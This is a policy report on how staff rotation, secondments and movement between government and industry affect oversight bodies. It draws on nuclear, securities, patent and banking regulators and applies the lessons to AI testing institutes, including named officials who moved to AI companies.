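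Day's group has since made nine recommendations, according to the European Commission's *Large-scale review*, and the Commission's own final report is due before the end of 2026. For now, a contract agent at the AI Office who wants to stay for good generally has to pass an open competition and then find a permanent post there.

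## What do planned rotation and secondments do to oversight?

An overseer loses months or years of learning with each planned move, and nobody has measured how much independence it gains. The loss is much smaller when people move to another job in the same agency than when they have to leave, as most professional staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency eventually do. Secondments can bring in skills that a testing body couldn't otherwise get, but a specialist who will return to an AI company can't safely work on everything the body does.

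Agencies usually rotate overseers to prevent capture, in which an official who deals with one firm for years comes to see its problems as the firm does. Rotation also spreads knowledge, because someone who has worked with several firms can tell when one is doing something odd. It prepares staff for broader jobs as well. Unlike the transfers that Indian politicians order, a planned move has a date known in advance, which leaves time to train a successor.

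### Inspectors who live near the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed "resident inspectors" at nuclear power plants since 1978. Before that, inspectors travelled from regional offices and spent about a quarter of their time at plants, according to GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation*, a 1983 report by Congress's auditors. Residents live nearby and work at the plant full-time, so they see far more, and they see the same company's staff every day. NRC's *Benchmarking*, a comparison with other agencies made in about 2024, counted 119 residents at 57 locations.

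The NRC has changed its limit on how long they may stay at one plant several times.

| Period | Longest normal stay | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 3 years | To keep inspectors objective |
| From 1981 | 5 years | Moving was expensive and inspectors were leaving |
| From 1984 | No fixed limit | GAO advised against compulsory moves |
| From 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity, a fresh look at each plant, and experienced staff for other offices |
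| From 1997–98 | 7 years | To save money on relocation |
| From 2025 | 10 years | Posts were hard to fill |

Staffing and money were the main reasons for most of the extensions. The seven-year limit began as a proposal to suspend moves for two years, which would save $1.75 million (Callan, 1997, *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*). Callan, then the NRC's most senior manager, thought the five-year limit had helped keep inspectors objective, but he gave no measurements to support this.

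### What a move costs in learning time

Residents told GAO they generally needed one to two years to get to know a plant. American plants didn't follow a standard design, and each company had its own way of running them. Some said it took a couple of years for isolated faults they had noticed early on to start forming a pattern, and that the pattern led them to a deeper problem.

An inspector who stays for T years and needs L years to learn the plant is fully effective for (T−L)/T of the stay.

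| Length of stay | One year to learn | Two years to learn |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 67% | 33% |
| 5 years | 80% | 60% |
| 7 years | 86% | 71% |
| 10 years | 90% | 80% |

If an inspector takes two years to learn the job, lengthening a posting from three years to five raises the share of it spent fully trained by 27 percentage points, but lengthening it from seven to ten adds only nine. Inspectors who are still learning do some useful work, and a newcomer may notice something the last inspector had stopped seeing.

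These percentages apply only to people who stay for the whole term, and many residents don't. If all of them stayed for seven years and their start dates were evenly spread, the average resident at any moment would have been at the plant for three and a half years. In 2023 the actual averages were 1.5 years for residents and 2.6 for senior residents, according to NRC's *Briefing on the Results of the Agency Action Review Meeting* (2024). Promotions and ordinary job changes must therefore end many stays long before the seven-year limit.

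The same briefing breaks these changes down by type. Added together, the figures for 2017 to 2023 give 204 moves:

- 57 people went to the same job at another plant
- 45 rose from resident to senior resident, some perhaps at the same plant
- 70 took other jobs in the NRC
- 32 resigned or retired.

Half of the 204 left the resident programme, and nearly a third of those left the NRC as well. Callan's figures for 1994 to 1997 are similar, with 37 of 109 leavers going outside the agency. About five in six of the 204 therefore stayed in the NRC, where a successor could still phone them.

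The programme still lost experience. Residents had spent an average of 7.0 years at the NRC in 2017 but 4.5 in 2023, while the average for senior residents stayed at around 13. This is partly because every resident who is promoted leaves a junior post for someone newer. The gap in inspectors' coverage of the plants also grew, from 6.1% in 2018 to 14.4% in 2023. One inspector commented that moving every seven years "makes this job difficult".

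### Why the limit is now ten years

In September 2025 the commissioners raised the limit from seven years to ten. Hanson (2025) argued in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* that compulsory moves made it harder to fill these posts and keep people in them. The decision, recorded in *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025), also opened the job to physical scientists as well as engineers. It let residents work from home full-time for up to three years at the end of a posting, so that they didn't have to move house immediately. The commissioners asked for a review of the effects after "an appropriate amount of time".

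Older evidence suggests that forced moves drive people out. When the NRC began sending regional inspectors to live near plants, it lost 17% of its reactor operations inspectors in a year, up from 3.5% the year before. Most of those who left had received notice of a move or had reason to expect one. New inspectors needed 18 to 24 months of training, so the losses left many posts filled by trainees.

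A longer limit may not fill many posts, though, because being able to stay ten years won't do much to attract engineers who don't want to live near a remote plant. The US Energy Department sets no limit for its representatives at nuclear sites, and most stay at one facility for their whole careers, but it has had trouble filling the jobs too. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which the NRC considers the most similar agency, dropped its guideline of three to five years in 2022 but has still had to advertise some posts repeatedly.

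The NRC's staffing had also started to improve before the new limit could have made much difference. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reports that seven resident offices were less than 90% staffed in 2025, an improvement on earlier years. The agency had been paying inspectors a retention incentive. It had also exempted senior resident posts at seven sites from its hiring freeze, when it expected to lose 10.8% of its total staff in a year (NRC, *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity*, 2025).

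### Does moving inspectors keep them objective?

GAO reported in 1983 that the NRC hadn't found lost objectivity to be a significant problem among its inspectors. In one case, the NRC suspended a regional inspector for 30 days for accepting free tickets from a power company's employee. Canada had kept two resident inspectors at each plant for about 20 years without requiring them to move, and its regulator hadn't identified any potential cases of lost objectivity.

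This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Free tickets are easy to recognise, but an inspector who has gradually come to trust a company too much may not know it, and may write fewer critical reports for anyone to question. The other agencies in the NRC's comparison weren't worried about objectivity either, but some had little reason to be. Energy Department representatives, for example, oversee their own department's sites. The Agriculture Department's food inspectors are a better comparison because they work in private plants with no limit on how long they stay, though most move to other jobs in the department after four years.

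GAO recommended encouraging moves without requiring them, and checking objectivity in other ways. A regional office could give a resident inspector a new supervisor every three years, send supervisors to the plant monthly, or lend the resident to another plant for two weeks. One resident explained why such visits help by asking how clean a "clean" plant should be, which is hard to judge after seeing only one. An NRC manual reproduced in GAO's report lists signs of trouble, such as an inspector who passes on the company's account of an event without checking it, or who becomes defensive when colleagues criticise the company. A supervisor can look for the same signs in a tester's reports on an AI company.

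The NRC now uses several of these measures alongside the limit. It discourages residents from attending social events with plant employees and makes them disclose earlier relationships (NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* (2022)). A rule from NRC (2026) requires residents at nuclear fuel facilities to spend at least a week a year inspecting another site. But such visits are easily disrupted. In 2025, a government shutdown caused the NRC's measure of whether power-plant residents were getting varied experience to fall to its worst rating.

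Exceptions create another difficulty. In 2024 the NRC kept its seven-year limit in one manual and described in another when managers could waive it. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that this inconsistency could contribute to the appearance of a conflict of interest. An inspector who stays for a ninth year may be objective, but outsiders will want to know who allowed the extension and why. The NRC removed the blanket limit from the first manual, and its staff concluded that existing safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity over ten years.

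The power plant rules in NRC (2026) also protect experience. Inspectors shouldn't normally move again within four years of a relocation, and a successor may start up to 12 months before the incumbent leaves. An inspector can return to a previous plant after at least four years elsewhere, and managers should consider whether the company's senior management has changed in the meantime.

### Seven years at the International Atomic Energy Agency

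The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Under what it calls a rotation policy, staff leave the organisation altogether. Professional staff typically start on a three-year contract and can normally stay for at most seven years, according to the IAEA's *Professional staff*.

The IAEA says its rotation policy gives member states back nationals with new expertise and gives the agency a steady supply of fresh knowledge. Departures also help the agency spread jobs among countries. Its member states have asked it to use retirements and the rotation policy to recruit more people from countries with few or no staff there, according to a staffing report (IAEA, 2025).

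New inspectors train for five or six months before going to any facility. They work under supervision at first and have a mentor for their first year. If that year counts as learning time, it takes up a third of an initial three-year contract, or a seventh of the longest normal stay. After seven years the agency loses an inspector who may have another 20 years of work left.

The seven-year limit has exceptions, and inspectors seem to get many of them. The IAEA says it employs around 385 designated inspectors and hires 15 to 25 a year. If everyone left after seven years, it would need to hire about 55 a year to maintain that number. Hiring 25 a year would be enough only if inspectors stayed about 15 years on average. The true average could be shorter, because some people may become designated inspectors after joining in another job, but the figures are hard to reconcile with a limit that applies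 to nearly everyone.

Generous exceptions preserve experience, but they also give managers a lot of power over who stays. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which audits UN bodies, recommended more transparency in how the IAEA grants long-term appointments (JIU (2012)). Inspectors need to be willing to annoy managers and influential governments, but a staff member hoping for an extension might avoid doing so.

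Pierre Goldschmidt (2010), a former head of the IAEA's inspection department, warned that the agency faced an "incipient crisis in staffing". It was competing with private employers for technical specialists, and he thought it had to reconsider both its rotation policy and its salaries to attract and keep them. His argument is as much about recruitment as institutional memory, since a physicist with a permanent job may not give it up for three years in Vienna.

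Some skills are needed so rarely that a seven-year limit could remove everyone who has used them. The IAEA can demand a "special inspection" when it can't get the information it needs by ordinary means. *IAEA Safeguards* (2019), a study by the Vienna research centre VCDNP, reports that the agency had formally done so at undeclared locations only once, in North Korea in 1993. Under the normal limit, everyone who worked on that demand would have left by 2000. The study attributes the power's disuse to the agency's reluctance, not to rotation, but officials are probably more reluctant to use a power when nobody on staff remembers how.

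IAEA inspectors who go home take their knowledge with them, and their governments may gain people who can run their own nuclear controls well. Some inspectors never go home because they get extensions or find other jobs abroad. The IAEA has an unusual reason to accept the loss, since the countries that benefit are its members. An AI testing body with a similar limit on tenure would mostly be training people for AI companies.

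### Rotation in an AI testing body

AI testing bodies are too new for anyone to have stayed seven years, so long service doesn't yet threaten their independence. If it starts to, they can rotate staff more easily than the NRC does, because testers don't have to live near a developer and may not have to move house when they switch to another company's models. The NRC has long had similar jobs at its headquarters. In 1997 the project managers there for each plant had a desired stay of three to five years, and they could change plants without moving house.

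Suppose an oversight body has four teams of three testers, each responsible for one developer. If one person in each team changes developer every year, everyone moves every three years, and two of the three always have at least a year's experience with the company. If all 12 change together every three years, the turnover is the same over time, but every team starts on the same day with no experience of its developer. A company could then claim that the last team had agreed to something, and nobody on the new team would know from experience whether it was true.

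Even when rotation is gradual, a tester has to learn another company's software and earn the trust of its engineers. Rotation is most useful for people who negotiate with a company or judge its answers, since they are the ones the company might win over. A specialist who builds biology tests for every developer's models is less exposed to any one developer, and may have nobody to swap with.

### Borrowed staff in Japan and the United States

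Secondments create planned departures too, but another employer usually has a say in when they happen. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in February 2024 inside its Information-technology Promotion Agency, draws people from ministries, public agencies and companies. Its first director, Akiko Murakami, came from an insurance company. Japanese ministries usually move career officials every two or three years. A secondee who stayed that long and needed a year to learn the work would be fully effective for only one or two years. The ministry would then get back someone who understands model evaluations, which would help if it has to regulate AI in hospitals or banks. Governments that send national experts to the EU AI Office get the same benefit when those experts return.

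In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, state and local governments and some non-profit organisations. An assignment can last up to two years and be extended by up to two more. The agency and the home employer negotiate who pays. The National Science Foundation has long used people on these assignments, whom it calls rotators, to help run its research programmes.

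The Act doesn't cover ordinary companies, so a federal testing body could borrow a Stanford professor this way but not an engineer from OpenAI. The engineer would need a government appointment and would have to resign or take a leave of absence. Academics may know less about how companies train their newest models, but they have fewer direct conflicts of interest. They can still have some if, for example, a developer funds their laboratory or gives it free computing time.

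The US Tech Force involves companies more closely. The federal personnel office announced it in December 2025, with a plan to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms across the government. Partner companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, were to supply some experienced managers and consider participants for jobs afterwards. No participant can complete a two-year term before the end of 2027, so it is too early to know how many will stay in government or what their teams will be able to do without those who leave.

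A two-year term suits a project with a clear end, such as replacing an old payments system. It suits AI model evaluation less well if the recruit builds a test in the second year and leaves before anyone uses it on the next generation of models. A fixed departure date also weakens the incentive to learn the agency's methods, as in Gailmard and Patty's model, and the prospect of a job at a partner company weakens it further.

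### When the secondee's employer makes the models

Suppose an engineer takes two years' leave from an AI company to work for a government testing body. If the engineer finds a serious fault in the company's new model, reporting it could delay the launch and annoy the managers who will later decide on the engineer's promotion. The engineer may also own company shares that would lose value. Even an honest engineer may find the company's explanations unusually convincing, having helped to write similar ones. When testing a rival's model, the engineer would instead be tempted to judge it too harshly.

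US law deals with part of this problem. Unless the government grants a waiver, a federal official generally can't take part in a particular matter that would affect the finances of an organisation where the official has a job or has arranged a future one. An engineer with a right to return to an AI company therefore has to stay out of decisions about that company's models. How much this recusal hampers oversight depends mainly on how broad it is.

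A body that receives 12 models a year needs four biologists if each can review three. Two of the four might be on leave from a company that makes four of the models. If they recuse themselves only from their employer's models, the other two can review those four and the body can still finish all 12. If they also recuse themselves from competitors' models, as Paul Christiano did from all evaluations at the US centre, they can review none. The body can then review only six models, the same number as it could without them.

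Narrow recusal doesn't stop secondees from learning confidential information about their employer's rivals. A secondee who never touches a rival's model may still hear at lunch that it failed a test, or see its release date in a shared calendar, and will take that knowledge back to their employer. The body can restrict access to each company's files, but it must be strict about meetings and informal conversation as well. Otherwise developers may refuse to share unreleased models, and a voluntary testing body can't make them.

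A secondee who has seen the final test questions could help an employer train a model to pass them, perhaps without intending to. The oversight body can ask secondees to help design a test and have permanent staff write the final questions.

These barriers weaken institutional memory. If only two people may see how a company's model performed, only those two can explain the result later, and if one resigns, only one person is left who can. A body that relies on secondees from several rival companies may end up with many small groups that aren't allowed to tell one another what they know.

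Disclosure is much less burdensome. The body can publish each secondee's employer, who pays their salary, what shares they hold and which work they are barred from. Rival developers can then object before testing starts, and readers can better judge how far to trust a report. But disclosure doesn't reduce bias in the secondee's judgement, so it works best as a check on whether the body is enforcing recusal.

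### Would an agency without them know enough?

The case for accepting these conflicts is that only a handful of companies train frontier models. A government that refuses to borrow their staff may have nobody who has recently trained such a model, and its testers could miss things that any engineer at those companies would notice. Independent testers also offer little protection if they don't know that a model can behave differently when given different tools.

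The case for seconding company staff is persuasive for some oversight work. Someone fresh from a leading company can explain how developers choose what to test, which safety measures they tend to skip when they are behind schedule, and which results are easy to make look good. The secondee can explain all of this without judging a particular model. The case is much less persuasive for deciding whether the employer's model is safe enough, because a permanent tester can ask the secondee general questions and then make that decision alone.

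Secondees' technical knowledge also goes out of date quickly. After 18 months in government, an engineer knows the agency well but may be a generation or two behind on their company's models. A body that relies on secondees for current knowledge therefore has to keep replacing them, and each replacement has to learn how it works. It needs permanent staff who can teach newcomers its methods and learn from them before they leave.

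## Does movement between AI companies and government weaken oversight?

The prospect of a job in industry makes some officials more lenient and others tougher, depending on what they decide and who can see their decisions. US patent examiners approved more applications from the law firms that later hired them. But lawyers at the US securities regulator who left for specialist defence firms had won heavier penalties than their colleagues had. The first head of the US AI testing centre and several other people have moved between governments and AI companies, but nobody appears to have measured whether this has affected AI oversight.

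### Going easy or showing skill

An official who hopes to work for a company can please it by going easy on it, and unlike bribery, this requires no agreement that somebody might expose. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) point out in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that officials and companies can learn from past behaviour and industry custom what each stands to gain from leniency.

An official can also impress a future employer by being good at the job. A company that expects trouble with a regulator wants someone who knows how investigations work, and a lawyer who has won difficult cases has shown that they do. The prospect of a company job may therefore make officials work harder. However, *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) raises the possibility that officials favour complicated rules because companies will pay more for someone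 who understands them.

Both predictions can be true of the same person. A tester might search hard for faults in most companies' models but less hard in one company's. A study of average toughness would not detect the difference.

If companies pay for knowledge of an agency, Gailmard and Patty's argument about short contracts needs correcting. A tester who hopes to join an AI company has a good reason to learn how the agency chooses its tests, even on a one-year contract. The agency gets a better-informed tester for that year, and a company it oversees may later benefit from what the tester learned.

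### What the company gains

When an official leaves for an AI company, the agency loses a staff member and the company gains someone who knows the agency's methods, whatever the official's motive. When a tester leaves for a university, the agency still loses a staff member, but no company gains that knowledge. *Dangerous Liaisons* (2013), a report by the watchdog group POGO, describes how former staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, use what they know to help companies influence the SEC's rules, contest its investigations, soften its penalties and win exemptions from the law.

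A tester who leaves government for an AI company may know which dangerous abilities the testing body looks for first, how many attempts it gives a model, and what score would worry it. The company could use this knowledge to find real faults earlier, or to train a model to do well on those tests without fixing the underlying fault. The tester wouldn't have to take any documents, since much of this is easy to remember.

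Brezis and Cariolle studied the 20 largest diversified US banks and found that the top five were more likely to hire the regulators with the most "bureaucratic capital", roughly their knowledge of the system and contacts in it. If AI follows the same pattern, the richest developers will learn the most about how governments test models.

### Securities lawyers who left for private firms

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 196 of them still worked at the SEC, 103 had left for private law firms, and 37 had gone elsewhere.

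About 93% of the cases ended in a settlement, so the researchers could learn little from counting wins. They used three other signs of toughness: how much the SEC collected in damages, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive. Charging a chief executive is risky for a job-seeker because it antagonises influential people.

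SEC lawyers who later joined private firms had collected more in cases that involved damages, but their cases did not differ measurably in the likelihood of criminal proceedings or a charge against the chief executive. The differences were larger for lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Compared with joining a mid-ranked firm for such work, joining one at the 75th percentile was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive.

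Talented lawyers may win more cases and also get more job offers. deHaan and colleagues adjusted for law school and experience, and argued that if talent were the whole explanation, lawyers who left the SEC would have looked tougher wherever they went, but they did not. This argument is only partly convincing, because the specialist firms may hire the best people. The explanation hardly matters for the SEC, because either way some of its toughest lawyers went to work for the other side.

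There were also some signs of leniency. On some measures, enforcement was weaker when SEC lawyers who later joined specialist firms worked in Washington, close to the agency's senior officials, or when the firms they joined already employed many former SEC staff.

The study's larger gap is that it leaves out cases the SEC never brought. A lawyer who wanted to do a company a favour could drop an investigation, and the SEC doesn't release data on those it investigates but doesn't charge. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at POGO, made a similar objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found that current and former staff were in contact long before cases reached litigation.

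### Patent examiners and their future employers

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) covers far more decisions, on just over a million US patent applications from late 2001 to 2015. The patent office granted 63% of them. Inventors usually apply through law firms, which like to hire former examiners. Each letter from the patent office has a cover sheet naming the examiner and the law firm, so both sides know who they are dealing with.

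The researchers compared each examiner's decisions about the firm that later hired them with their decisions about other firms, adjusting for each firm's usual success rate. Examiners were 8.5 percentage points more likely to grant a patent to their future employer. Simpler comparisons gave a difference of up to 11.9 points. Because the patent office assigns applications within each technical field more or less at random, examiners can't have produced this result by choosing easy applications.

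However, an examiner might approve a firm's applications and later choose to work there simply because they respect the firm. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked at firms that had not hired the examiner but had offices in the same ZIP code as the one that did. Examiners approved about 5 percentage points more of these firms' applications, and 2.3 points more for firms elsewhere in the same city. They also approved more applications from firms near their old university, where many later found work. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such preference.

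The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Patents granted to examiners' future employers also received 21–27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that examiners were approving weaker applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that these findings don't imply an explicit deal, because unspoken expectations would produce the same pattern.

### Careers in banking and drug regulation

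Lucca and colleagues collected the online CVs of 34,064 people who had worked for US bank regulators. They found that more regulators left for private employers when enforcement was strict. They reasoned that fewer would have left at those times if regulators were trading leniency for jobs. The researchers call this evidence "admittedly naïve", since it can't rule out favours in individual cases. Banks also need people who understand regulators more when enforcement is strict, so they may have hired former officials who hadn't been strict themselves.

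Their figures on tenure are more useful for judging institutional memory. About 88% of people who started in bank regulation in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. The CVs may exaggerate this change, because people might leave out short jobs from the 1980s. Better-educated staff left sooner, and departures rose when the economy was strong. A testing body that employs highly educated specialists during an AI boom should expect the same difficulty keeping them.

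In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) studied 994 listed financial firms, 31% of which had a former regulator on the board or in upper management, according to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*. When a firm announced that it was hiring a former regulator, its share price rose by 0.6% on average relative to its industry. In the next quarter, the volatility specific to that firm's shares was lower by about 7.5% of its mean, and the firm reduced its debt relative to its size.

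Financial firms that hire former regulators seem to want their expertise in managing risk more than favours. Shive and Forster found little evidence that firms faced less enforcement or lower fines in the two years before and after such a hire. They could count only the enforcement that regulators made public, and concluded that any favours were "not flagrant".

Research on drug regulators has mostly established where staff went after leaving. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced 55 US Food and Drug Administration reviewers of blood and cancer drugs. Of the 26 who left, 15 (27% of all the reviewers) later worked or consulted for the drug industry, as KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma* reported in 2016. Prasad worried that the chance of such a job might make reviewers more agreeable, but the analysis found no impropriety, according to The Scientist's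 *Q&A*. Data on reviewers' later jobs can't establish whether they had judged any drug too leniently.

### Why patent examiners and securities lawyers differ

Examiners have more freedom to do favours than SEC lawyers do. Supervisors have to review a junior examiner's decisions, but they are busy and under pressure to process applications quickly, so they approve most of the decisions. A civil case at the SEC ends up in court, where a judge and opposing lawyers can see how well the SEC has argued it.

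Outsiders are also much less likely to notice a favour from a patent examiner than one from an SEC lawyer, because newspapers cover large fraud settlements, while one weak patent is hard to spot among hundreds of thousands. If SEC lawyers do go easy on companies, it would be safest to do so before anyone outside the agency knows there is a case, a stage that deHaan and colleagues couldn't observe.

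The employers also want different things. A firm that defends companies against the SEC sees how good the government's lawyers are, and an aggressive opponent would make a valuable colleague. A firm that files patent applications wants them granted, so it has less reason to value an examiner who keeps rejecting them.

Finally, Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same examiner treated different firms, while deHaan and colleagues mostly compared lawyers with one another. The second comparison could miss a lawyer who was hard on nine firms and soft on the tenth, because that lawyer would still look tough on average.

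AI testing resembles both jobs in some ways. Trying to break a model's safeguards is like arguing a case against a skilled opponent, because success is easy to recognise and may impress the company being tested. OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly credited AISI for finding vulnerabilities in their models, so a tester who wants to work at either company has a good reason to look for more.

Deciding what a result means is more like examining a patent. A tester who calls a fault minor, or accepts a company's explanation for a strange score, makes a judgement that few people can check and that could spare the company a delayed launch. If the prospect of a job does make AI testers more lenient, the leniency is more likely to show in these judgements than in the number of faults they find. Publication would make leniency easier to notice, but the US centre has stopped publishing its research.

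The incentive may be strongest at the EU AI Office, because its contract specialists know from the start that they have to leave within six years. An official in the last year of a contract may be judging a company's safety measures while looking for a job in the same small industry.

### Newer studies still disagree

Cox and Thomas, in *Revolving Elites* (2019), described the research on SEC staff who leave for the private sector as inconclusive. Later work on other agencies hasn't settled the question.

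In *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, Duchin and Wang (2024) studied the heads of 50 US agencies from 2000 to 2022. Agencies took 53% more enforcement actions a year under heads who had moved between government and the private sector than under heads who had not. Their rules were also more complex, which fits the suspicion that officials write rules that make their own knowledge more valuable. But presidents choose these heads and may send people with business experience to agencies that would have been busy anyway. The paper also gives its sample as roughly 500 people in one place and 1,338 in another.

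About 69% of the agency heads had worked in the private sector before their appointment, and they were more than twice as likely as the others to work there afterwards. AI testing bodies recruit heavily from AI companies, so the staff with the most recent experience may also be the most likely to leave.

Duchin and Wang review other research, including several studies that suggest leniency. Insurance commissioners who later joined the private sector had been more lenient, and German firms faced fewer enforcement actions after they appointed serving regulators to their boards. Companies also got faster approvals from the US Department of Agriculture in the period before they hired its former officials. But audit firms tended to hire former inspectors after receiving bad inspection reports, which looks more like an attempt to fix a problem.

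### AI officials who joined companies, and researchers who joined government

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US centre, oversaw the agreements that let it test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She is now Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, according to her biography on the Concordia forum's website (*Elizabeth Kelly*). The centre reached agreements with both companies, so the existence of Anthropic's agreement is not evidence that she favoured her future employer.

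Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, helped lead the state's working group on frontier AI. In January 2026 he became a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, and later stepped down to join the company, Anthropic announced. His job as its first chief global affairs officer includes managing relations with the US government, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*.

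Researchers have also moved from AI companies to government. Paul Christiano and Jade Leung came from OpenAI, Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind, and Collin Burns came from Anthropic for a few days. Christiano now has both a government role and a seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

People who come from industry bring skills, but they can also bring an outlook that favours it, according to the review *Rethinking revolving door research* (2026). deHaan and colleagues checked for this in a smaller set of 195 lawyer-case pairings and found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who had not. That is only mildly reassuring, because a lawyer from a defence firm has usually had many clients, while an AI researcher may have spent years on the same models the government is testing.

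None of these moves is evidence of misconduct. *The Political Sociology of NICE*, a study of how the UK assesses medicines, makes the same point about individuals, but adds that theories of capture predict more industry influence where such moves are common. As with AISI's leavers, the known cases mostly involve prominent people. These people understand government and have contacts there. Someone who built AISI's biology tests and then joined a developer could bring more knowledge of how to pass them than these people would, and the move might never be reported in the news.

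### Matt Clifford and ARIA

Matt Clifford wrote the UK government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. In September 2026 he joined Anthropic as managing director of international affairs, responsible for its dealings with governments outside North America. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that he planned to keep the ARIA post. ARIA doesn't test or regulate AI models, but its funding decisions can affect AI companies.

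A letter to Parliament from the science minister, McDonald (2026), explains how the government handled the conflict. Officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July. During August they agreed that he could stay at ARIA if he kept out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and didn't use its information to help the company. Anthropic's appointment of Clifford became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the government with questions. Clifford decided to resign from ARIA on 6 September.

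Clifford said he had finished his first full term in August and didn't want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. According to Stan, the Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Both accounts may be partly true. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported that Onwurah said questions about the conflict of interest remained even after Clifford resigned.

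Clifford stayed on as chair until 6 November, under stricter conditions, so that ARIA could prepare for his departure. During those two months, ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. Clifford also had to make sure that his public position didn't help Anthropic raise money or raise its profile. These rules protected ARIA's independence, but they also prevented it from taking on joint projects with a leading AI company, however useful, until he left.

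The minister's letter suggests that the government hadn't prepared well for a case like Clifford's, though the minister doesn't accuse Clifford of misusing his position. The official who agreed to the safeguards was an interim permanent secretary in a department that the new government had just created. The minister later asked his staff to look for ways to strengthen the process.

Clifford's resignation ended the conflict between his two jobs, but he kept the knowledge and contacts he had from government. Darling (2026) objected mainly to this in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, arguing that British start-ups would now have to compete with the country's best-connected AI lobbyist, who was supposed to be their champion.

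### No measured effect on AI oversight so far

No study appears to have compared how AI testers treated their future employers with how they treated other companies. One reason is that there are too few decisions to compare. If testers normally passed 63% of models, the rate at which patent examiners approved applications, and passed 73% of models from their future employers, a researcher would need about 340 decisions in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. A body that evaluates 30 models a year would take more than 22 years to make those 680 decisions.

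The method used to study patent examiners would also work less well on AI testers, even with enough data. It compares how leniently examiners treat a firm that might hire them with how they treat firms that almost certainly won't. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and a good tester could reasonably hope for a job at any of them. If testers were equally lenient towards all of them, comparing companies would not reveal it.

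Case studies could still help. An outside reviewer with access to a testing body's files could check whether staff about to join a company had dropped planned tests of its models, softened the wording of reports, or accepted explanations that colleagues had doubted. Such a review wouldn't reliably measure the average effect of these moves, but it could find a serious problem in time to correct it.

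### The rules on new jobs and shares

The three governments restrict different things.

| | After leaving | Shares while in office |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Senior staff may not contact their old agency to influence it for one year. Nobody may ever represent a company in a specific matter they worked on personally. | Officials may not work on matters that affect their own investments, with an exemption for small holdings. |
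| United Kingdom | Senior civil servants, and some others, need approval for new jobs for up to two years. | Staff must declare relevant shares, and their department can tell them to sell. |
| European Commission | Staff must report new jobs for two years. The Commission can forbid or limit a job related to their last three years of work. | Staff may not hold interests that could compromise their independence in companies the Commission deals with. |

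The American one-year limit applies to staff whose basic pay reaches 86.5% of a particular executive salary. A breach can lead to a fine or up to five years in prison. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) note in *Closing the Revolving Door* that staff near the threshold are typically high-ranking executives. Many of a testing body's engineers therefore probably fall below it. The limit also restricts only contact with the agency, so a former director can start work at an AI company the day after leaving and advise it privately, as long as somebody else talks to the agency.

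Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* explains that US officials also have to step aside from matters involving a company while they negotiate for a job there. This rule is useful for AI oversight because it applies while the official can still do the company a favour, but it can't cover the months in which someone merely hopes for an offer. Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden each added an ethics pledge with its own limits, in 2009, 2017 and 2021, so the restrictions have depended partly on who was in office.

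In Britain, the most senior officials normally can't lobby the government for two years after they leave. Since October 2025, the Civil Service Commission, which granted AISI's hiring exemptions, has also advised on these officials' new jobs. The rules carry no legal penalties and work mainly because former officials care about their reputations. Clifford was a board chair and not a civil servant, and the department assessed his case under a separate code for board members of public bodies.

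The European Commission has the strongest formal power because it can forbid former staff from taking a particular job. Its most senior former officials are also banned, in principle, from lobbying old colleagues for 12 months about matters they handled. The power to forbid jobs is hard to reconcile with the six-year limit on contract staff. A specialist who has spent three years investigating AI developers may have to leave the AI Office because of that limit, and the Commission could then forbid the most obvious next job.

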